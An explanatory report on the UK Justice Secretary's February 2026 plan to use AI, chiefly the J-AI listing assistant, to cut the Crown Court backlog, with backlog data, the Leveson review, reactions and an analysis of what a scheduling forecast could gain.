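# David Lammy's February 2026 plan to use AI to cut court backlogs in England and Wales

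## What is the court backlog, and who runs the courts?

The Crown Court tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, usually with a jury. In February 2026 it had a backlog of almost 80,000 unfinished cases, about twice as many as at the end of 2019. On 24 February David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, told the Microsoft AI Tour in London that artificial intelligence would help courts to schedule hearings, transcribe them and summarise judgments. The announcement was part of a wider programme to reduce the backlog. How far AI can help depends on why the cases are waiting and who has the power to schedule them.

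### From charge to trial

A criminal case usually starts with a police investigation. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes in court, decides whether to charge the suspect for all but minor or routine offences. Nearly every case goes first to a magistrates' court, the lower criminal court. There a professional district judge or a panel of lay magistrates hears it without a jury. Lay magistrates have training but need no legal qualification.

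Which court tries a case depends on the offence, as the Ministry of Justice's *A Guide to Criminal court statistics* explains. Magistrates try "summary" offences, such as speeding and minor assaults. They send "indictable only" offences, such as murder and rape, to the Crown Court after a brief first hearing. Either court can try "either way" offences, such as theft and dangerous driving. When Lammy spoke, magistrates could send an either way case to the Crown Court if they thought it serious enough, and the defendant could insist on a jury.

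In the Crown Court, a defendant who pleads guilty is then sentenced. One who pleads not guilty gets a trial date but can still change the plea at any point, including on the morning of the trial. The Crown Court also hears appeals from the magistrates' courts and sentences some people convicted there. Jury trials made up about 1% of all criminal cases in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026).

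"Backlog" here means the Crown Court's open caseload, the cases it has received but not yet completed. Official statisticians count a case as open until every charge against every defendant has a final result. They exclude cases in which a defendant is missing and the police have a warrant for their arrest. The count includes appeals and sentencing, so it is larger than the number of cases waiting for a jury. It can never reach zero, because even a court without delays has cases in progress. At the rate the court completed cases in late 2025, the open caseload was about eight months of work. The magistrates' courts had a much longer queue, about 373,000 cases in September 2025, but half were minor matters that one magistrate can decide without the parties present.

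### Who controls what

The Ministry of Justice pays for the courts. Its head, the Justice Secretary, is also the Lord Chancellor. The ministry funds capacity in "sitting days", each of which is one judge hearing cases in one courtroom for one day. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), an agency of the ministry, runs the buildings, staff and computer systems. Judges, who are independent of ministers, decide the cases. Their head is the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr.

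Judges also control listing, which means deciding when, where and for how long a case will be heard, and by which judge. *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, which the government commissioned from the retired senior judge Sir Brian Leveson in 2024, treats listing as a judicial process, although court officials called listing officers do much of the daily work under a judge's direction. Which judge hears a case and which defendant waits longest can affect the fairness of a trial, which is a good reason to keep these decisions away from ministers. In a statement to the UK Parliament on the day of the speech, Lammy accepted that the judiciary is responsible for listing and that the government's job is to support it. Ministers can therefore pay for scheduling software but cannot order judges to follow its suggestions.

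Much of the joint work goes through the Criminal Courts Improvement Group, which brings the criminal justice agencies together and has been chaired by a senior judge since 2021. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), the group's work includes a National Listing Framework and co-ordinating the responsible use of AI. The police, the CPS, the prisons and HMCTS still have separate budgets and priorities, and often separate computer systems. Leveson considers this fragmentation one of the system's main faults.

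### From 38,000 cases to 80,000

The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) shows that the court backlog was shrinking until 2018. It started growing in 2019, before the pandemic, and has grown every year since.

| Year | Cases received | Cases completed | Open on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 98,130 | 103,618 | 33,188 |
| 2019 | 102,487 | 97,373 | 38,341 |
| 2020 | 95,549 | 76,572 | 57,378 |
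| 2021 | 95,594 | 93,399 | 59,008 |
| 2022 | 94,798 | 90,124 | 63,142 |
| 2023 | 107,417 | 102,149 | 67,599 |
| 2024 | 121,659 | 114,237 | 74,472 |
| 2025 | 120,693 | 114,490 | 80,462 |

A little under half of the rise in the backlog since the end of 2019 happened in 2020. Most of the rest came after 2022, when the courts were completing more cases than they had in 2019 but receiving more than they completed.

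The latest official count available to Lammy in February 2026 was 79,619 cases at the end of September 2025, from the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025). By June 2026 the number was 80,829. Statisticians revise these figures slightly between releases, which is why the total for the end of 2019 also appears as 38,105. Figures in older articles can differ by more. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation (2025), officials found errors in the Crown Court data in spring 2024, and the ministry then cancelled two quarterly releases. The government could not tell the UK Parliament the true figure, around 73,000, until December 2024, after an outside audit.

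The length of the wait matters more to the people involved than the number of cases in the queue. In the third quarter of 2025, defendants who pleaded not guilty had a median wait of 45.9 weeks between their case's arrival at the Crown Court and its first main hearing, up from about 27 weeks before the pandemic. The median for all defendants was only 10 weeks, because about six in ten plead guilty and their cases tend to move quickly. Measured from the offence, which is closer to how a victim would count, the median Crown Court case took 350 days to finish, up from 254 at the end of 2019. More than 20,000 cases had been open for a year or longer, including 31% of the sexual offence cases. The worst-affected courts were scheduling trials for 2030.

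Leveson quotes a victim who reported a crime at 25 and, at 30, said "the only memory I've got of the second half of my 20s" was of the court system. Research by the Victims' Commissioner, which Leveson draws on, found that courts had adjourned and relisted some people's trials seven times or more. Some victims withdraw, though Leveson concedes that the evidence on when and why they do so is limited. Defendants are waiting too, and the number in prison awaiting trial nearly doubled from about 8,800 in 2018 to 17,000 in 2024.

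### Why the backlog grew

Governments cut the Crown Court's capacity while its caseload was falling, and were slow to restore it when the caseload rose again. New cases fell from about 150,000 in 2010 to 102,000 in 2019. Over the last four of those years, by Leveson's account, ministers cut the court's annual allocation from about 109,000 sitting days to about 82,000. New cases then rose by 19% in five years. The government funded a record 110,000 days for 2025/26, but the ministry's projections implied that the court needed about 126,000 just to keep up with demand. Leveson estimated that the available judges could sit for at most 113,000 days, so more money alone could not have closed the gap within the year.

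The pandemic caused the sharpest rise in the backlog. During the first lockdown, the numbers of new and completed cases both fell by nearly half, but new cases recovered sooner, and by the end of 2021 the backlog had grown by about 20,500 cases. It had just begun to shrink when criminal barristers went on strike over legal aid fees for four months of 2022. Over the whole of that year, the backlog grew by another 4,100 cases.

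Cases also take longer to try. Jury trials for the most serious offences used about 11 hours of court time on average in 2001 and more than 22 in 2024. The mix of cases has changed too. Between 2018 and 2024, the number of sexual offence cases arriving for trial doubled to about 10,400, and cases of violence rose from 13,600 to 25,700. Leveson also points to decades of reforms that take up court time, such as the duty on prosecutors to disclose evidence that might help the defence, better protection for vulnerable witnesses, and fuller written directions to juries. He thinks these reforms are valuable and does not want to reverse them. The Crown Court completed 120,135 cases in 2016 and fewer in 2025, despite a record allocation of sitting days.

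Digital evidence adds work before a trial as well as during it. Leveson estimates that printing the contents of an ordinary 256-gigabyte phone would take around 50 million sheets of paper. At the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the largest frauds, the average case grew from about two million documents in 2010 to six million in 2017, and by January 2025 its biggest live case had 48 million. Few cases are that large, and the number of documents is a poor guide to how many court days a case takes. But investigators and lawyers have to search the material before a trial can start, which is probably why Leveson looks to software for help.

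There are also fewer experienced criminal lawyers. The number of duty solicitors, who give suspects free advice at police stations and magistrates' courts, fell by around a quarter between 2017 and 2024. The number of barristers doing publicly funded criminal work dipped and then recovered, but the share with between eight and 22 years of experience fell from 44% to 31% in six years. The number of King's Counsel, the most senior barristers, doing such work also fell by a quarter.

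Many of these problems come to a head on the morning of a trial. Officials call a trial "effective" in the Crown Court once the jury has taken its oath. A "cracked" trial ends on its date without a hearing, because the defendant pleads guilty or the prosecution gives up. An "ineffective" trial does not go ahead on its date and needs a new one. In 2019, 50% of Crown Court trials were effective, 34% cracked and 16% were ineffective. By 2025 the ineffective share had reached 25%, which on about 30,000 trials means roughly 7,500 for which witnesses and lawyers prepared in vain. (Leveson gives lower rates, 11% for 2016 and 16% for 2024, because his base also includes trials that courts took off the list before the day.)

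The most common reason for ineffective trials in the last quarter of 2025 was overlisting, which means scheduling more trials than the court can hear. It accounted for 26% of them. Courts overlist on purpose because nearly a third of trials crack, and a court that listed only as many as it could hear would often leave a judge with nothing to do. If it lists too many, some witnesses are sent home without giving evidence. Better forecasts of which trials will crack would help courts decide how many to list, and this is the most obvious use for a scheduling tool. But they would not prevent the 11% of ineffective trials caused by the defendant's absence or the 10% caused by the prosecution not being ready.

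Delay also causes more delay, because a defendant whose trial is years away has less reason to plead guilty now, especially if the witnesses may give up. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of defendants who pleaded guilty to all charges only at their fourth hearing or later rose from 12% to 22%. By then, the police, lawyers and court had often done much of the preparation for trial.

Experts disagree about the main cause of the backlog. Leveson points to chronic underfunding. The ministry's day-to-day spending for 2025/26 was 14% lower in real terms than in 2007/08. Russell Webster, who writes on criminal justice, cites an Institute for Government report for the view that court inefficiency is probably the main contributor. The two explanations overlap a good deal, since one could blame the same lost court day on either money or management. Prisoners arrive late partly because full prisons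 hold them far from the right court, and courtrooms stand empty partly because HMCTS has £1.3 billion of overdue repairs.

### The Leveson review

Shabana Mahmood, Lammy's predecessor as Lord Chancellor, announced the review on 12 December 2024. Its first part, on the structure of the courts, appeared on 9 July 2025. Mahmood told Parliament that day that the government strongly agreed with Leveson's finding that the system was "broken", according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025). Leveson wanted the police to settle more of the minor cases out of court and magistrates to hear more of the rest. He also proposed a new division of the Crown Court, in which a judge and two magistrates would try cases of middling seriousness without a jury. Sitting days would eventually reach 130,000 a year under his proposals.

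The second part, published on 4 February 2026, made 135 recommendations on efficiency, with technology a recurring subject. Leveson recommended AI tools to help judges with listing and to summarise the schedules of evidence that prosecutors must review for disclosure. He also recommended piloting AI interpreting in preliminary hearings, but not in trials or sentencing. He asked for computer systems that can exchange data, so that staff don't have to retype information another agency already holds. On the day of Lammy's speech, Law360's *Leveson Warns Justice System Faces Disaster Without AI* (2026) reported Leveson's warning that prosecutors faced "disaster" if they could not use AI to work through the growing volume of digital material.

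Leveson's case for technology follows from his diagnosis. If the safeguards that lengthen trials are worth keeping, and judges and lawyers are scarce, then some time has to be saved in handling information around the trial. He declined to suggest that AI should wholly replace judges in sentencing, even if that would speed up the courts. His first report also gives some reason for caution about how quickly technology could help. It notes reports that courts still lacked reliable Wi-Fi, video screens and microphones. Common Platform, the criminal courts' case management system, had a difficult introduction, and the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found in 2023 that it had harmed justice outcomes. Court staff later told Leveson's team that the system had much improved.

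Leveson did not guarantee that his proposals would succeed, and he insisted that efficiency measures would fail without more money and structural reform. On the day the second part of his review came out, Lammy (2026) agreed in a written statement, *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, that efficiency was no "silver bullet" and promised a response in the coming months. An interim response followed within three weeks, on 24 February.

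## What did Lammy announce on 24 February 2026?

The interim response was one of four documents that the Ministry of Justice published that day. A morning press release covered the courts' budget. Lammy then gave his speech at the ExCeL centre in east London, and the ministry published its text along with a second press release summarising it. The interim response was in a written statement to Parliament. The documents overlap a good deal but differ on some details of the AI plans, including whether the pilot of the listing tool had started.

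### Investment, reform and modernisation

In *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, Lammy divided his programme into three parts. The published text omits some political passages from the speech.

Lammy promised to invest in more hearings by funding unlimited sitting days in the Crown Court in 2026/27, and as many cases in the magistrates' courts as the ministry thought they could handle. The morning press release, *Highest ever courts funding deal agreed to deliver faster, fairer justice*, put the year's settlement for courts and tribunals at £2.785 billion, up from £2.538 billion. For the first time, ministers and judges had agreed firm funding for three years at once.

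The reforms would reduce the number of jury trials by having magistrates keep more cases and a judge sitting alone try Crown Court cases with a likely sentence of up to three years. Both changes were already planned before the speech. Lammy had announced the judge-only courts in December 2025, without the two magistrates in Leveson's version, as the Law Gazette pointed out. In the speech, he said that juries heard only 3% of criminal trials anyway (and 1% of all criminal cases). He expected juries to keep about three-quarters of Crown Court trials.

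Modernisation covered scheduling, video hearings, prisoner transport and most of the AI. The main new product was J-AI, an assistant that would flag cases needing attention, estimate how long each would take and find room for extra cases. Lammy also described tools that staff were already using or testing. Probation officers had recorded more than 150,000 meetings with Justice Transcribe, the ministry's transcription tool, and some immigration judges were using the same technology to help write notes and remarks.

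Lammy said that with no action the backlog would reach around 200,000 cases by 2035. He projected that the new money would reduce that to about 174,000, and reform to about 87,000. He gave no estimate for modernisation, the third part of the plan and the one that includes the AI, but hoped that more efficient courts could "really bear down on the caseload".

### The commitments

The table lists the main promises for the courts. It leaves out Lammy's plans for prisons, probation and victims' services, most of which had already been announced.

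| Commitment | Money or date | New, already piloted, or from Leveson? |
|---|---|---|
| J-AI, an AI listing assistant | No sum; national rollout "as soon as possible" if the pilot succeeds | From Leveson; pilots already under way |
| National Listing Framework, from the Lady Chief Justice | No date | From Leveson |
| AI transcription of more hearings | No date or separate sum | Tests already under way |
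| AI summaries of judgments | No date or separate sum | Pilot already under way in magistrates' courts |
| AI to anonymise court material | No date or separate sum | No pilot mentioned |
| Larger Justice AI Unit | Over £12 million in 2026/27 | New money for an existing team |
| Justice AI academy and fellowships | No date or separate sum | New |
| Unlimited Crown Court sitting days | 2026/27 | New |
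| Court repairs and digital upgrades | £287 million in 2026/27 | New settlement |
| 21,000 magistrates | By 2029 | New funding for recruitment |
| Judge-only trials | Bill "soon" | Announced in December 2025; adapted from Leveson |
| Blitz courts in London, starting with assaults on emergency workers | April 2026 | Already in use in some areas; endorsed by Leveson |
| Case co-ordinators in every Crown Court centre | No date | Already piloted; from Leveson |
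| More video hearings | No date or separate sum | From Leveson |
| Ministerial oversight of prisoner transport | No date | New body, in response to Leveson |
| Bus lanes for prison vans | No date | Already in use in four cities; from Leveson |
| Green traffic lights for prison vans in London | No date | New pilot |
| More judges filmed when passing sentence | No date | Extension of existing broadcasts |
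| Digital systems for the civil courts | Over £50 million for the County Court and £20 million for the High Court | Partly a continuation |
| Support for legal technology companies | £1.5 million a year for three years | Continuation |

The £12 million was the only sum specifically for AI in the courts and the wider justice system, equal to about 0.4% of the courts settlement. None of the AI tools had a delivery date. The written statement accepts or takes up only four of Leveson's 135 recommendations by number, and Lammy promised a full response "in due course".

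### Where the documents differ

The name J-AI appears only in the speech. In the second press release, *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system*, the ministry said HMCTS would pilot an "AI-assisted listing assistant". The heading in the written statement, UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), is "AI-assisted listing tool". These are almost certainly the same tool, and Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* treated them as one.

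The differences in what Lammy said about the tool are bigger. In his speech to the Microsoft audience, he said the ministry "will pilot" it, but in his statement to the UK Parliament he said pilots had already begun at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts. He described it in the speech as an assistant for judges, but in the statement as a way to give listing officers better information about how long cases would take. Both may be right, but the statement describes a more modest tool. He also said in the speech that J-AI was "based on technology already being used in the NHS", whereas in the statement he said only that the ministry was drawing on the health service's innovation and technology. The method J-AI would replace is "basic spreadsheets" in the speech but pen and paper in the other two documents.

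Lammy told Parliament much less about the AI programme than he told Microsoft's guests. His statement to Parliament leaves out transcription, summaries of judgments, the £12 million and the academy, perhaps because it was mainly a reply to Leveson. Only the press release mentions the plan to anonymise court material.

The statement goes further than the speech on sitting days. Lammy said in the speech that the Crown Court would have no limit on sitting days "next year", and the morning press release has the same wording. In the statement, he spoke of removing the cap in "26/27 and beyond". Only the speech mentions the traffic-light pilot. The two texts also give different figures for the UK's trade surplus in legal services, £8.9 billion in the speech and £7.4 billion in the statement, and neither explains the difference.

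### "On the point of collapse"

Lammy said that the government had inherited "a justice system on the point of collapse in every arena". He had just talked about prisons running out of space, which would have left the police unable to make arrests and the courts unable to jail anyone, and about the delays facing victims. Legal Cheek's *Justice Sec Lammy unveils AI courts plan to tackle criminal case backlog* reported his claim more narrowly, saying he had described the court system as "on the point of collapse" when Labour came to power.

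The press release made the line about collapse easy to misread because its extract from the speech omits the passage on prisons, leaving only an ellipsis between the Toronto courthouse and that line. In the written statement, Lammy used a similar phrase, "on the brink of collapse", to describe the criminal justice system.

### The comparison with Toronto

Lammy began and ended the speech by talking about his visit to the Ontario Court of Justice in Toronto. He had made the visit by 12 January, when Nation.Cymru's *Lammy defends plan to restrict jury trials* (2026) mentioned it. He called the courthouse "digital by design" and "purposefully paperless", praised its quick judge-only trials, and said he had felt like a visitor from another time.

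The building was part of what impressed him. John Hyde, a Law Gazette journalist who had visited a few months earlier, described a spotless 17-storey courthouse with 63 courtrooms, which opened in 2023 and replaced six older sites. It cost about £518 million, partly funded by a type of private finance that the UK government stopped using for new projects in 2018. London's new flagship court is costing £600 million and will have 18 courtrooms.

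Ontario's digital system is a filing system. Its core, the Digital Information and Repository, stores every "information", the document that sets out a criminal charge, in a cloud database. Courts can endorse, retrieve and share these documents electronically, and staff scan related papers into the case file. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Digital Information and Repository Provincewide Rollout* (2026), the system was running in Toronto and two northern regions by June 2026 and was due to reach the rest of the province that autumn, so Lammy saw one of the more advanced parts of Ontario.

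Ontario launched a newer court platform in Toronto in October 2025, but not for criminal cases. The Ontario Bar Association's *Ministry of the Attorney General* (2025) gave spring 2027 as the expected date for adding them. Some lawyers who used its public portal for other cases told QP Briefing that it was causing unpredictable delays. Lammy did not claim that the Toronto court used AI, and his visit is a better argument for digital case files and spending on buildings than for J-AI.

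Ontario has court delays too. CTV News' *Cases collapse at Toronto's newest courthouse amid 'staggering' number of closures* described a youth's trial at the courthouse soon after it opened. On one day in March 2023, five of 12 courtrooms were shut and the court could give the case only an hour. The trial was postponed to July, when the charges would have been more than two years old, but in June the court permanently halted the case because of the delay.

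Canadian courts can do this because the constitution guarantees a trial within a reasonable time. In *R v Jordan* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada set ceilings of 18 months for trials in provincial courts such as Ontario's and 30 months in the superior courts. A judge must end a case that exceeds its ceiling unless prosecutors can show exceptional circumstances. Schmitz (2026) reported in *Top judge backs Jordan juggernaut, warns bar against filing fake AI-generated precedents* that the ruling had led to the dismissal of thousands of cases. Canada's chief justice, Richard Wagner, defended the ruling but said that "one stay of proceedings is too many". England and Wales have no such ceiling. An opinion piece in The Critic argued that the ceilings, not the absence of juries, reduced Canada's backlogs, since most trials there had been judge-only for years. That is plausible, but if so, some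 of the reduction came from cases that ended without a verdict.

Lawyers objected most to the comparison with Canada's judge-only trials. Laura Hoyano, an emeritus professor of law at Oxford and Canadian-qualified barrister, had criticised it in January. The Criminal Bar Association's *Monday Message 12.01.25* (2025), which dates from January 2026 despite its title, repeated her points. When Canadian prosecutors proceed by indictment, the procedure for more serious charges, defendants can usually choose between a jury and a judge alone, but Lammy wanted to deny defendants in England and Wales that choice.

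*Canadian justice 101*, by Hoyano and Kimberg, provides good evidence that trials without juries are faster. When a defendant in Ontario can still switch between a jury trial and a judge-only trial, lawyers estimate how long the case would take each way. The judge-only estimate is commonly half the jury estimate or less, so a case that would need five to seven days with a jury might take one to three without. Judge-only trials save time because there are no jurors to select, instruct or wait for, and because a judge can adjourn a trial that overruns and get on with the next one. These are only lawyers' estimates, and they exclude the time a judge spends writing the judgment, but they suggest a larger saving than the 20% Lammy quoted. Hoyano and Kimberg doubt that his version would achieve it, because a judge would have to predict the likely sentence before hearing any evidence, and because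 Canadian defendants trust their system partly because they have chosen it.

### First reactions

Most of the early argument was about juries. Lammy encouraged it by telling reporters that the Bar could be a "conservative profession with a small 'c'", according to the Law Gazette. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, welcomed the sitting days but said that restricting juries would bring "negligible gain". Karl Turner, a Labour MP and former shadow justice minister, told the Law Gazette that the ministry's modelling was "make-believe". The government introduced its Courts and Tribunals Bill the next day.

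The Victims' Commissioner, Claire Waxman, welcomed the money but said that investment and efficiency measures would not be enough alone. She supported the government's position on reform, warning that demand would outstrip supply unless the Crown Court's structure changed.

Fewer people commented on the AI. Richard Atkinson, a former president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, supported new technology if it was reliable and fair. But he said it was no "silver bullet" and could not replace spending on buildings and staff, according to *Magistrates and judges to use more AI, says Lammy* (2026), a Sky News report carried by Coast FM. He also insisted that humans must make all decisions.

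According to the same report, at least 21 police forces were still using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, after its errors had contributed to a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans attending a football match at Aston Villa. Lammy had criticised that episode, but at the Microsoft event he praised his department's rapid adoption of Copilot and promised a stronger relationship with the company. Microsoft (2026) counted about 6,000 delegates and said that the government had chosen the event for the announcement. Lammy named no new contract with Microsoft, and the transcription tool he praised most, Justice Transcribe, was the ministry's own. The two tools were easy to confuse in that setting, and Legal Futures' *Lammy backs LawtechUK for next three years* credited Copilot with the probation transcripts that Lammy had attributed to Justice Transcribe.

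## How does the AI listing assistant work, and what have its pilots shown?

Of the AI tools in Lammy's speech, J-AI is the most directly connected to the backlog. It is meant to forecast which Crown Court cases will have problems and how long each will take, so that courts can fit more trials into the same courtrooms. Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts had begun testing it by the time of the speech. Neither the judges' July response to Leveson nor the ministry's October press release about the government's response includes any results.

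### Phones, diaries and spreadsheets

A Crown Court case normally gets its trial date at the plea and trial preparation hearing, where the defendant enters a plea. Pump Court's *Making trials run on time* (2026), a guide from a barristers' chambers, describes the clerk phoning the list office for a date while the lawyers wait. Until October 2026, the kind of date depended partly on local practice. Some trials got a fixed date. Others went on a "warned list", meaning the court could call them at short notice during a set period, or became "floaters", with a date but no assigned courtroom.

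Listing officers schedule trials using lawyers' estimates of their length, made long before anyone knows how much of the evidence will be in dispute. If a trial overruns, the next one may lose its courtroom, and if it ends early, the room may stand empty. The defendant may also plead guilty on the morning of the trial, or a witness may not come. If the defendant is in custody, the trial must normally start within 182 days of the case reaching the Crown Court, though a judge can extend the limit for good reason. When a court brings a trial forward to meet this deadline, somebody on bail usually waits longer.

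Each trial also needs a suitable judge, lawyers who aren't in another court that day, and perhaps an interpreter. Moving one date can disrupt several others. Much of the skill of listing is knowing the local courts and lawyers, which is hard to record in a spreadsheet. Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts Overview* recommended better training for listing officers, a review of their grading, and software to help them.

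### The tools other courts already had

*Scheduling and listing*, a March 2025 HMCTS case study, describes courts that had relied on paper diaries, unconnected spreadsheets and basic calendars. HMCTS has been replacing these methods since 2016, but it left the Crown Court until last. It built ListAssist for the civil and family courts and the tribunals, and added a scheduler to Common Platform for the criminal courts. Magistrates' courts in Mold, Kent, Essex and Redditch tried the scheduler in autumn 2024.

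| Tool | Where | What staff can do with it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListAssist | Civil and family courts, tribunals | List routine hearings automatically; see free rooms in several buildings; study how long hearings take | In use throughout England and Wales by March 2025 |
| Common Platform scheduler | Magistrates' courts | View, create and change court sessions; plan more than six months ahead | In use in Wales and the South East from early 2025; other regions to follow |
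| J-AI | Crown Court | Get forecasts of problems and trial lengths; find room for more cases | Pilots at two courts from February 2026 |

The two older tools are mainly shared calendars. In March 2025 HMCTS was still planning to give magistrates' courts a two-week view of their bookings and a way to edit several hearings at once. It mentioned the Crown Court only as a "potential expansion". Common Platform already had basic listing functions, which courts used for most criminal hearings, so they were not relying only on "pen and paper".

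Staff told HMCTS that the new tools were easy to use. The agency gave no figures for hours saved or hearings gained, so the case study is weak evidence that J-AI will reduce the backlog. It is mainly relevant because forecasting trial lengths requires accurate records of past trials, and HMCTS admitted that under the old methods it had no reliable data on the use of courtrooms, staff and judges' time.

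Poor data could make J-AI fail in ways that are hard to see from its output. If a court books a trial for three days, it finishes in two, and nobody corrects the entry, a model trained on such entries would learn how long courts book trials for, which listing officers already know, instead of how long trials last. Even the official Crown Court statistics have had serious errors. Developers can check the records of two pilot courts by hand, but could hardly do so for the whole country. Leveson wanted scheduling tools and live data inside Common Platform alongside the AI, and the AI probably depends on them.

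### What J-AI would do

In February Lammy said J-AI would flag problem cases, estimate trial lengths and find room for more trials. In June the ministry said in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* that a new AI tool would identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. It didn't call the tool J-AI, but it is almost certainly the same one.

A case needs attention if, for example, the prosecution has missed a deadline for serving evidence or nobody has booked an interpreter. Simple rules would catch many of these problems, provided the deadlines and bookings are recorded electronically. A statistical model could also use the history of similar cases to estimate the chance that a trial will collapse. Either kind of warning helps only if someone has time to act on it, such as by chasing the lawyers, which is one reason the ministry is also recruiting case co-ordinators.

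To predict how long a trial will last, a model would compare the case with past ones that had similar charges and numbers of defendants and witnesses. According to the Law Gazette, the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a conference of the Criminal Courts Improvement Group that matching judges' expertise with courtroom data could help predict how far trials would run over or under schedule. The spread of likely lengths matters as much as the average. If half the trials of a certain type take two days and half take four, a court that books the three-day average will be wrong every time. Trials have also been getting longer, so a model trained mainly on old cases would tend to underestimate the time needed.

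The software would use its other forecasts to find room for more cases. It would look for a gap in the schedule, then for a case that fits it and whose judge, lawyers and witnesses can all attend. Knowing which cases are ready for trial makes this much easier, because a court can offer them a gap that opens at short notice. But a case may not stay ready, because lawyers who are free in March may be in another trial in April.

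Grouping similar hearings seems to need AI least. A court that wants to hear all its cases of assault on emergency workers in one fortnight can find them by the offence charged, and some courts ran such "blitzes" before J-AI existed. Software might help by finding cases that need the same specialist prosecutor or are likely to end in a guilty plea.

Carr was more cautious than Lammy about the order in which these uses would come. She said that the new tools, if successful, could flag the risk of overruns and ineffective trials, and only "in the longer term" identify cases that should have priority. A court can later check whether a trial overran as forecast, but who should wait is not a question of fact, and she insisted that judges would keep that decision.

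### The NHS connection

Lammy described J-AI as NHS-based technology in his speech but was vaguer in his statement to the UK Parliament. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told the Criminal Courts Improvement Group that the tool used "technology and thinking" that had become commonplace in the NHS. Neither minister named an NHS system, hospital or supplier. The evidence for the connection is therefore only what the ministers said, and it is unclear whether J-AI shares any software with the NHS or only an idea.

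Borrowing the idea is sensible because courts face much the same problem as hospitals planning their operating theatres. A hospital doesn't know exactly how long each operation will take or whether every patient will turn up, so it risks either leaving a theatre idle, which wastes surgeons' time, or cancelling an operation, which harms a patient.

But most patients want their operation to happen, whereas a defendant may benefit from delay. A defendant who is thinking of pleading guilty may wait to see whether the trial gets a courtroom. Hospitals also do some operations thousands of times, which gives a model many close comparisons, while a trial with four defendants and contested phone evidence has fewer. Success in the NHS would show that forecasting can help a busy public service, but it would be weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts will be in court.

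Lammy told the Microsoft audience that J-AI would process "all the information and data available to the judiciary", a description too broad to identify its inputs. He did not say who had built it or what type of model it used. The functions he listed would suit an ordinary statistical model trained on past cases. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, could also draw on judges' orders and lawyers' notes, but might misread them.

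### How much a forecast could help

The gain would come from using courtroom slots that are left without a trial. In an invented example, a court has 150 slots and each trial takes exactly one. On average, 70% of trials are ready to go ahead on their date, and the rest crack or fail for other reasons. If the court lists one trial per slot, it hears an average of 105 trials and leaves 45 slots unused.

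So the court lists 200 trials, giving 100 of them a slot each and pairing the other 100, two to a slot. The trials listed alone produce 70 hearings. The chance that neither trial in a pair is ready is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so 91% of the 50 shared slots are used, which adds 45.5 hearings for a total of about 115. But in 49% of the pairs both trials are ready, so the court has to turn away about 25 trials whose witnesses came for nothing.

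Now suppose 100 of the 200 trials each have a 90% chance of being ready and the other 100 each have a 50% chance. A tool that could tell them apart would let the court list the reliable trials alone and pair the doubtful ones. The reliable trials would produce 90 hearings. At least one trial would be ready in 75% of the 50 pairs, which adds 37.5. The court would then hear about 127 trials and turn away about 13.

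| How the court lists its trials (invented figures) | Heard | Ready but turned away | Slots without a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 trials, each alone | 105 | 0 | 45 |
| 200 trials, nobody can tell them apart | 115.5 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| 200 trials, the tool sorts them perfectly | 127.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 200 trials, the tool puts 80% of each group in the right place | 123.2 | 16.8 | 26.8 |
| 200 trials, the tool gets every one the wrong way round | 99.5 | 40.5 | 50.5 |

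The tool's forecast affects only how many ready trials get a courtroom, not how many courtrooms there are or how many cases are ready. In every version with 200 trials, 140 are ready on average. A tool that makes some mistakes still provides roughly two-thirds of the benefit, but a badly misleading one is worse than having no tool.

Real courts would probably gain less than the 10% in the example. Listing officers can already tell some of the doubtful cases from the sound ones, so they already do better than chance. Trials also vary in length. And courts can't sort cases only by how likely they are to go ahead, because the judges' new listing rules, in force since 1 October 2026, normally give a fixed date to cases where delay would do most harm. Overlisting causes roughly 2,000 ineffective Crown Court trials a year, if its share in late 2025 is typical. Better pairing could prevent at most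 about that many, though the tool might also find extra cases for courtrooms that would otherwise be empty.

The example also shows how a useful tool can be unfair to some people. When the court can't tell reliable trials from doubtful ones, any trial that is ready has a 17.5% chance of losing its slot. Perfect sorting halves the total number of people disappointed and cuts the risk for the reliable group to zero, but it raises the risk for a ready trial in the doubtful group to 25%.

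Which cases end up in the doubtful group depends on what the model learns from past cases. If domestic abuse victims have often withdrawn, a case may get a low score even if the victim is determined to give evidence. A prisoner's case may score low because the jail is far from the court and the van is often late. Some of the people turned away will then give up, which will make the forecasts look correct in the records. The new rules offer some protection. According to Pump Court, fixed dates should normally go to cases with traumatised witnesses and to flexibly listed trials that the court failed to reach the first time.

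Before Lammy announced J-AI, Lawal and Oswald (2025), academics at Northumbria University's law school, identified organising caseloads as one of the main potential uses of AI in the courts in their *Response to Sir Brian Leveson’s Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*. According to the summary of their response, speed should not be treated as the key metric, because inaccurate outputs can cause serious harm further along in the criminal justice system. For a listing tool, this means counting whose trials are turned away as well as how many. The algorithmic transparency record, the government's standard form for describing such tools, would be a good place to publish those numbers by type of offence and group of defendants.

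### The pilots at Preston and Isleworth

A working version of the tool existed by late February. Sackman told the conference that she had "had a play around" with it and that it could be "game changing". Lammy told Parliament that, if the pilots succeeded, the tool "could materially ease the burden on judges". Neither minister said how many cases the pilots would cover, how long they would last or which courts would serve as a comparison.

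Sackman gave more detail in a parliamentary answer on 9 March. According to Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, the agency's criteria for the pilot would include:

- less administrative work in listing
- more timely and consistent listing
- more accurate listing, with less of it to redo
- better use of court capacity.

HMCTS would also ask judges and staff how usable the tool was and how much confidence they had in it.

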